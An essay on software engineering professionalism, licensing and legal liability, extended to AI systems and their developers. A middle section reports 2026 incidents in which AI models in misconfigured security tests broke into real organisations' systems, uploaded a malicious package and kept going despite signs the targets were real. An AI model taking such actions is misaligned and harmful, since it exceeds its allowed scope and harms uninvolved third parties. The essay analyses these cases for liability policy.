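For Thomas, competence requires much more than writing code without mistakes. The 2009 chapter describes an airliner that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, partly because the pilots could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft was landing in a crosswind on a wet runway with only one landing gear touching the ground, and its systems determined that it was still flying. The systems behaved as their designers had specified. A formal proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification did not correctly allow for this kind of landing.

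*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report that Thomas co-edited, concludes that only a tiny proportion of failures come from bugs in code, and that by far the largest class comes from mistakes about what the system needs to do. It makes an exception for security vulnerabilities, which are overwhelmingly mistakes in code. This qualifies Thomas's case about defects, because the number of faults per 1,000 lines is a reasonable guide to how exposed a program is to attackers but a poorer guide to whether it will cause an accident.

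McDermid, Thomas and Redmill wanted safety engineers to combine software engineering with risk analysis and knowledge of how people will actually use a system. Somebody has to write sound rules for foreseeable situations, predict what else might happen, and understand the system well enough to cope with events that nobody predicted. Different people can do these jobs.

The 2007 committee said developers should be able to show explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Suppose a company makes a pump that gives hospital patients a painkiller. An explicit claim would be that the pump exceeds the prescribed dose less than once in a million hours of use, provided the nurse loads the right concentration. "The pump is safe" would be too vague. The evidence might include a proof that the software enforces the limit, tests of the motor, and a study of how often nurses load the wrong concentration, since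 the committee counted people as part of the system. The company would then have to combine the claim and the evidence in a "dependability case", an argument that someone independent can check. The committee treated software as "guilty until proven innocent", so the burden of proof would be on the company rather than the regulator.

Expertise matters because the committee did not prescribe any method. The company could use whatever language and tools it liked, but its engineers would need to know established good practice and justify departing from it. Thomas goes a little further on method, writing in an online profile that software engineers should use mathematics for the same reason other engineers do, to prove a design's critical properties before putting anyone at risk.

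The National Research Council committee also wanted it to be explicit who is professionally and legally accountable if the system falls short of its claims. A purchase contract, a certification scheme or a professional licensing scheme could settle this, depending on the circumstances. The committee added that nobody should regard software as dependable if the supplier disclaims any remedy for failure. It was sensible not to insist on licensing, because it had found little evidence about the benefits of certification schemes of any kind.

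### How a profession could enforce its standards

As a consultant and expert witness, Thomas had routinely seen commercial software projects with ambiguous requirements, no version control for key documents, and no time or budget for correcting the errors that testing found. Some companies priced the work to win the contract and planned to recover their profit later. The British Computer Society (BCS) and the Institution of Engineering and Technology both had codes of practice. But Thomas, who had served on policy committees at both, wrote in *professionalism* (2014) that there was "no appetite" in either for disciplining members over such practices.

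Tockey ran two certification schemes for the IEEE Computer Society, a US-based professional body. He said that candidates signed a code of ethics, and that he would revoke a certificate "without question" if anyone proved a breach.

Thomas asked how this would work. He wanted to know whether the society would wait for complaints or investigate when the press reported a failed project, and how it would establish the facts and get past commercial confidentiality. He also asked what would happen if the engineer took the society to court, and whether it was insured for that. He could see how to act once a court had found fraud or some other crime, but not how anyone could enforce standards of competence in a field with "so much professional disagreement" about how to build and check software. He told Tockey he was looking for a method to copy in Britain.

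Queensland regulates engineers by statute through a public board, the Board of Professional Engineers of Queensland (BPEQ). Engineers there must register with the Board, work under the direct supervision of a registered engineer, or follow a prescriptive standard. According to BPEQ's *Become a RPEQ*, the law dates from 1930, and the requirements for registration include a recognised degree, five years' experience and an interview. The Board can investigate complaints and prosecute. An unregistered person who practises as an engineer can be fined up to $200,000, according to Engineers Australia's *Protect maintain uphold how Queensland pioneered engineering registration* (2022).

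Legal powers of this kind should make facts easier to establish than under Tockey's scheme, which depends on somebody supplying proof. They also reach people who would never join voluntarily. The Australian engineer Squair (2014) observed in *professionalism* that engineers who would behave well anyway sign up to voluntary schemes, while the others stay away. But these powers do not put an end to legal challenges. Squair reported that many engineers thought the Board's procedures unfair and its standard of care stricter than the ordinary law of negligence.

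The Queensland system also relies on complaints. Squair explained that it was originally meant to regulate small consultancies, such as one that designs a retaining wall for a homeowner. The homeowner knows who designed the wall and can see if it fails, but a patient who receives too much painkiller does not know who programmed the pump or whether the program was to blame. A software profession would probably need to investigate serious failures without waiting for a complaint, as Thomas's question about press reports suggests.

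Neither scheme settles Thomas's hardest question, which was how to judge competence when experts disagree about method. The 2007 report offers a partial answer, because a disciplinary panel could ask whether an engineer claimed more than the evidence supported without deciding whether formal proof is better than some other method. Thomas's list of failings also helps. Experts may disagree about how much documentation a project needs, but hardly any would defend a plan with no time to fix errors, so a profession could at least act on the worst work.

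Queensland has not really tested this on software. In 2014 the Board did not recognise software engineering as an area for registration. None of the 19 areas now listed in BPEQ's *Areas of Engineering* is called software engineering, although the description of information, telecommunications and electronics engineering mentions software. The Board closed a separate area called Computer Systems to new applicants in December 2021.

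### Rules that leave room for better methods

In June 2015, Squair predicted that a law prescribing a process would have unintended consequences. In reply, *Another unbelievable failure (file system overflow)* (Thomas, 2015) compared such a law with the Health and Safety Executive's approved codes of practice. The 1974 Act sets the goal of reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable. An approved code describes one good way to meet that goal, and a company that follows the code has done enough to comply on the matters it covers. A company that finds a better way may use that instead, so the codes avoid a common complaint about regulating engineers, that rules fix today's methods in place.

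An approved code might, for example, recommend programming languages that check the length of incoming data automatically. A company could still use an older language if it could prove that its program never writes past the end of its memory. A prescriptive rule banning the older language would not allow this.

Thomas said that this kind of regulation "does not inhibit innovation", which is a little too strong. A company that departs from the code has to show that its alternative is good enough, and many small companies will follow the code because that is cheaper. Still, allowing alternatives is a good answer to the claim that regulation must stop technology from changing. It also makes competence more important, because someone has to judge whether the new method is as safe as the old one.

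### The case against licensing

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main American computing societies, historically opposed licences for software engineers. In May 1999 its council called licensing premature and said it would not solve software quality problems. A year later ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM feared that the public would take a licence as an assurance of reliable software, which software engineers did not yet know how to give.

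*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports the unanimous conclusion of an ACM task force that the American "professional engineer" licence would be neither practical nor effective for safety-critical software. Candidates had to pass an eight-hour exam that covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The exams were multiple-choice because candidates had sued over subjective marking, but multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test judgement about safety. Most states exempted company employees from licensing, and they write nearly all safety-critical software. Most licences also lasted for life and left engineers to decide which kinds of engineering they were competent to do.

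These are strong objections to the American licence, but a different law could address many of them. Queensland Rail's *Fact Sheet About Engineering Registration Requirements in Queensland* confirms that Queensland's rule applies to employees. The Board of Professional Engineers of Queensland also limits engineers to the areas in which it has registered them and requires 150 hours of further training every three years.

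The task force's two deeper objections were that nobody had agreed on what engineers of safety-critical software should know, and that a licence, which tests only for minimal competence, would do little for the quality of critical systems. The first is still serious, and is close to Thomas's own doubt about judging competence. The second is less persuasive given the projects he described, where minimal competence would have been an improvement. However, those were commercial projects, and developers of safety-critical systems may already do better.

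Knight and Leveson also warned that licensed engineers could face malpractice suits, and that juries and insurers would gradually come to decide what good practice is. Tockey saw personal liability as part of the purpose of licensing. Only one engineer on a project that threatens public safety would need a licence, and that person would take on all the liability by approving the work. This fits badly with Thomas's preference for making companies liable, but a law could require a licensed engineer's approval and still hold the company liable.

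In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, the computer scientist David Parnas (2002) argued that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in traditional engineering products, so the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to software developers too. This argument is hard to answer in principle. If the public needs protection from a badly designed mechanical brake, it needs the same protection when software controls the brake.

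The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas engineering board among the exam's developers. It had attracted 81 candidates over five sittings when NCEES, the national council that ran it, announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. Steve McConnell once suggested that 5–10% of software engineers need a licence, which would be 100,000 to 200,000 people in a workforce of two million. The exam's failure shows that software engineers will not seek a licence they do not need, but it is weak evidence about a compulsory licence, which would give them a reason to take the exam.

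### Britain and the argument for regulation now

Britain relies on voluntary schemes. *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, an undated post from the British software company Black Marble, found no plan to license software engineers and opposed a licence for all IT professionals. The government's code for software vendors is also voluntary and applies to companies.

Keith Oborn, a BCS member giving a personal view, suspected that senior managers had rushed the failed computer migration that locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts. He thought that staff bound by externally regulated standards could have refused to go along with it.

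In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, the software engineer Pete Warden argued that programmers should be held accountable in something like the way structural engineers are. But he thought that controlling who may practise "just won't work", because the United States has about two million software engineers and many are self-taught. This is a good objection to licensing everyone, but a much weaker objection to the kind of rule Thomas mentioned in 2013, which would apply only to the engineer in charge.

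Warden also doubted that engineers could stop a dangerous release, since an executive can overrule them and replace anyone who quits. A voluntary charter does little to prevent this. A statutory licence would do more, because the replacement would also need one and would risk losing it by approving the release. The company might then move the work abroad. Queensland's law covers engineers anywhere who work on projects for Queensland, but a similar law for software would be harder to enforce because programs are harder to inspect than highways.

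Warden's plan begins with voluntary accreditation, compulsory ethics teaching in computing degrees, and new rules in industries that already have strong regulators, such as health and transport. He also wants an anonymous system for reporting safety incidents, like the one NASA runs for aviation, which would help answer Thomas's question about how a profession learns of failures. Each project would have one owner with the power to veto decisions that affect safety. Executives could still sack the owner, but if the owner had objected in writing and cited a recognised code of ethics, a later lawsuit against the company would be more likely to succeed. The threat of a lawsuit would matter most where the company could not disclaim liability in its licence.

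## How the case applies to AI systems and their developers

### What Thomas has said about AI

Thomas's most direct statement about AI is a short reply to the engineers' mailing list in June 2023, when members were discussing whether neural networks would make their safety methods obsolete. Les Chambers, an Australian engineer, thought that code reviews and verification were already "gone", and that regulators who clung to old processes would be overrun. Thomas (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, replied that those who create risks should have to control them adequately and provide evidence that they have done so, and that "AI doesn't change that." In September he sent the list a link to a piece on AI safety by McDermid, his co-author on the 2009 chapter, under the heading *Useful article on AI and safety by John McDermid* (Thomas, 2023). He does not appear to have written at length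 about AI since.

Much of modern AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights to fit large amounts of data, so no programmer chooses them. In a June 2017 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas, 2017), Thomas recalled Alan Turing's prediction that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Thomas thought it likely that organisations would use AI systems long before anyone could show them to be safe, secure or free from unacceptable discrimination. He also thought most countries would lack the power to regulate the technology in a way that shared its benefits and risks fairly. On machines more intelligent than people, he said it was not yet clear whether AI would bring extraordinary progress or whether this would be "our final century".

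That October, in *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?* (Thomas, 2017), Thomas said that manufacturers must show a driverless car to be safe before it is licensed for public roads, but predicted that commercial pressure and competition between nations would put such cars on the roads well before then. He wanted an international standard for the data a car must record and preserve, so that investigators could establish who was liable for a crash. Even with the data, he warned, the developers of a machine learning system may be unable to explain what it did. A software update could also invalidate all the testing behind the car's licence.

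Thomas has not said how his proposals for strict liability should apply to the companies that train AI models. Any such application is therefore an inference from his argument, and some parts of the argument apply to these companies much better than others.

### How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe

Thomas suggested one possible criterion for licensing a new model of car. The manufacturer would need evidence that gives 99% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than the average human driver, whatever the road, traffic or weather. He took 1.8 deaths per billion miles as the human standard. He did not calculate the mileage this would require, but it can be derived from that rate. If a car causes deaths at a rate *r* per mile, the chance that it will drive *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). For 99% confidence, that chance must be no more than 1% for a car that only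 just matches human drivers. The car would therefore have to drive *n* = ln(100)/*r* miles without causing a death, which is 4.6 divided by 1.8 per billion, or about 2.6 billion miles.

| Miles driven without a death | Chance that a car no safer than a human driver would manage this |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 84% |
| 500 million | 41% |
| 1 billion | 17% |
| 2.6 billion | 1% |

A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 51 years to cover the required 2.6 billion miles. A fleet of 100,000 would need six months, but by then the public would already be sharing the road with 100,000 unproven cars. Even a car ten times safer than a human driver would have a 37% chance of causing a death within those miles, and one death would raise the requirement to about 3.7 billion. If every update restarts the count, no manufacturer could realistically finish the test.

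The standard may be a little too strict. Thomas's figure seems to count only people killed inside cars, and adding pedestrians and cyclists would raise the human death rate and lower the mileage required. Serious injuries would also provide evidence faster. Britain had about 13 serious injuries for every road death in 2015, so at that ratio about 200 million miles without one would give the same confidence about injuries. A low injury rate would suggest that deaths will also be rare, but wouldn't guarantee it.

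One company's driving record, good or bad, is also not evidence about another company's software. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had to suspend its service in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries in San Francisco. Good records at other companies would not have made those cars safer. Thomas was right that test driving cannot justify a licence by itself. But a regulator that required cars to meet his criterion before release would in practice ban them, including any that would save lives.

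### Whether harmful behaviour is an avoidable defect

Thomas's case for liability relies on defects that competent engineers could have avoided. An engineer can point to the line of code that causes a buffer overflow, and a formal proof can show that no such line remains. When a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian, there may be no faulty line, because the program can do its arithmetic exactly as designed and still fail through the combined effect of a huge number of weights. There is also usually no adequate specification to prove the program against, because nobody can define a pedestrian, or a helpful answer, precisely enough.

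Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the traditional requirement that engineers understand almost completely how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so developers cannot rely on keeping faults out. They also count a system's departure from behaviour that people "implicitly expected" as a failure.

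Their remedy is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional methods. If a network controlled a painkiller pump, for example, a guard could cut off the flow at a maximum dose whatever the network recommended, and engineers could prove the guard correct. This is harder for a car, because a guard that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them first, which itself requires machine learning.

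Other safety engineers have reached similar conclusions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to the mailing list apparently by Ladkin, reports that nobody the writer knew who was revising IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, could see how a deep neural network would meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them were drafting a separate document on how to enclose such networks safely within critical systems. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They think existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems if engineers add methods designed for machine learning.

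Thomas's premise that suppliers could avoid most defects at reasonable cost is still persuasive for the system around a neural network, but not for the network itself. This weakens a negligence claim, because a developer can argue that nobody knows how to do better, but it arguably strengthens the case for strict liability. A developer that must pay for whatever harm remains has a reason to add guards, fund research, or keep the product off the market until the risk is lower, and a court doesn't have to decide which of these was reasonable. The EU's new product liability directive, which Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) confirms extends to AI, falls short of full strict liability because it lets developers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

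### Tests that reached real companies

A series of incidents in 2026 provides a hard case. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said that the model had no internet access. As is normal for such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products.

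In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic had said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, but it changed its mind after more analysis. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased towards interpretations that let them continue.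 It found no single cause in their training, and its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The misconfiguration is the kind of defect Thomas complains about. Isolating a test from the internet is ordinary engineering, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's tests had been isolated as intended. The model's behaviour is different, because no engineer could have found and removed a faulty line of code, but it can change. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because a model may behave differently when it is in a simulation.

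The incidents also fit Thomas's claim that other people suffer the consequences of poor engineering. The victims had no contract with Anthropic and no chance to inspect the tests. Anthropic had its own reasons to investigate, and eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. But its first search missed an incident from January, and it found that incident only in August. Unless the developer finds an incident, the victim may have no way of learning that an AI model was responsible.

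### Who would have to pay

English law has few civil liability rules written specifically for AI. One exception is the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Most other claims depend on the general law. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a group of barristers, with academic and other advisers, tries to explain how the existing rules apply. The statement was published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It does not bind the courts, but senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the Taskforce and lawyers expect the statement to be influential.

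An AI system is not a legal person, so a claimant has to sue a person or a company. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the developer, or the business that puts the system to use, is highly likely to be liable for harm the system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Anthropic would struggle to use that exception because it had reported milder recklessness in earlier models, and these models were under instructions to attack something. It could reply that it reasonably relied on its partner to seal off the test, which would raise the same dispute between integrator and component maker that Ladkin described. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses a similar incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the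 AI platform Hugging Face. It predicts that judges will reject the excuse that "the AI did it".

Causation is a more difficult obstacle for a victim. A claimant must ordinarily show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Mills & Reeve describe how experts might test this by rerunning a system with different prompts and scenarios, much as Anthropic did. Suppose such a test shows that a model does harm in 80% of runs, and proper training would have reduced this to 30%. If the better-trained model would have done harm only in runs where the actual one did, proper training would have prevented 50 of every 80 harmful runs, or 62.5%. This is more than half, so the claimant wins. If proper training would only have reduced the figure to 50%, it would have prevented 37.5% of the harmful runs, and the claimant would get nothing even though the developer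 made harm much more likely.

Courts can sometimes make causation easier to prove. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that they can treat a claimant's evidence more generously when the defendant failed to keep records, and that in one line of injury cases they accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. They have not extended that exception beyond personal injury, so it may not help a company whose database an AI agent has entered. The Taskforce accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation, according to the Law Gazette.

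The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help such claimants. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. It would also have covered claims by businesses, which the product liability directive does not. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025, and Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* reports that the formal withdrawal came later that year, amid a wider reaction against over-regulation. Thomas asked in 2017 for accident data that investigators could use, but he does not seem to have commented on this proposal.

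Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises the Taskforce's view that the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Developers are also unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, defends such limits. He says the creator of a model, like the creator of a web browser, cannot ensure that nobody misuses it, and that liability would leave such tools to big companies with large legal teams.

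Howard's argument is good for cases of misuse, where somebody else chose to do harm, but it is weak when a model breaks into a company that nobody asked it to attack. In a discussion that Thomas joined in 2023, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested a rule that deals with this case better. When AI replaces human judgement, he said, the manufacturer should be liable for anything that would have been negligent if a person had done it. A human security tester who ignored signs that a target was real would probably be negligent, so the model's manufacturer would be liable, and nobody would have to find a defect in the weights. The rule would be less useful for tasks that no human can do. Thomas did not say whether he agreed with it.

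The 1974 Act's health and safety duties have no exception for AI. They would apply to a factory robot controlled by a neural network, but not normally to a database break-in.

### Code that AI wrote

Code written by a language model raises fewer new problems, because it is an ordinary program. Engineers can review it, test it and sometimes prove it correct, and a proof is equally good whoever wrote the code. Liability should therefore stay with the company that chose to supply the program. The Taskforce takes a similar view of professionals. Whittaker explains that a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its output, because AI is a tool and the person using it still has a duty of reasonable care.

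Courts decide what counts as reasonable care partly by looking at the standards of competent members of a profession and the guidance of its professional bodies. Thomas thought British software development failed every test of being a profession. A court would therefore have much less guidance when judging a software supplier than when judging a doctor or an architect, and the supplier could argue that hardly anyone reads all the code their tools produce. An enforceable professional standard would make negligence easier to prove, so Thomas's proposals for liability and professional standards support each other.

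*AI Hallucination Cases* gives "no" as the quick answer to whether code from a language model can satisfy the standards for safety-critical software. These standards typically require evidence about how developers produced a program as well as what it does, so a company would have to supply that evidence or persuade the standards' writers to accept proof instead.

### When the loss is larger than the company

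Liability can make a developer treat other people's losses as its own, but only up to the value of its assets. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), writing about catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems, point out that losses could exceed a company's ability to pay.

A developer with £10bn of assets might have a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing £1,000bn of damage. If a £200m precaution would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected loss to society by £500m, so it would be well worth taking.

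| Arrangement | Most that victims could recover | Expected saving to the developer and its insurer | Is the £200m precaution worth it to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | £10bn | £5m | No |
| Liability plus £50bn of compulsory insurance | £60bn | £30m | No |
| Enough assets or insurance to pay in full | £1,000bn | £500m | Yes |

The precaution pays for itself only if at least £400bn is available for compensation. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because claimants who no longer have to prove carelessness still can't collect money the company doesn't have. Compensation would also be meaningless if a disaster killed most of the people who might sue.

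Compulsory insurance would still help victims recover more, and an insurer could inspect the developer and charge more for bad practice. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Kierans and colleagues look to nuclear energy, where the law typically makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, requires it to hold insurance, and caps what it must pay. The cap makes the risk insurable but leaves the public to bear the largest losses, so governments license and inspect the plants rather than rely on liability to keep reactors safe.

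The law professor Gabriel Weil takes the argument for strict liability further in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He compares developing the most advanced AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries even if they were careful. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* objects that innovative technologies have often flourished because the law limited their liability, citing COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches among its examples. These two examples are weaker than they look, because the companies were protected from lawsuits only in fields where regulators had already checked their work. American regulators authorised the vaccines before doctors could use them, and they license each company's launches.

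Approval before release would allow a regulator to demand the £200m precaution whatever the developer could afford to pay afterwards. But the regulator would struggle to know what to demand, because it can't measure a one in 1,000 chance of disaster from a few hundred tests, and Anthropic's own checks did not anticipate its incidents. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on things they can verify, such as whether a dangerous test is really cut off from the internet. They would also have to start before release, because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A revocable licence to develop and test the most capable systems would cover that stage, though an overcautious regulator could hold up useful systems for years.

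Thomas has endorsed part of this approach. He said driverless cars must be shown to be safe before anyone licenses them, and his 2023 principle puts the burden of evidence on whoever creates the risk, as the National Research Council committee did in 2007. He has not called for compulsory insurance for AI developers or for a licence to train models. His closest proposal is the rule he mentioned in 2013, that a project's chief engineer should be chartered. Applied to AI, that rule could require a named, qualified engineer to confirm that a test is isolated before it begins.
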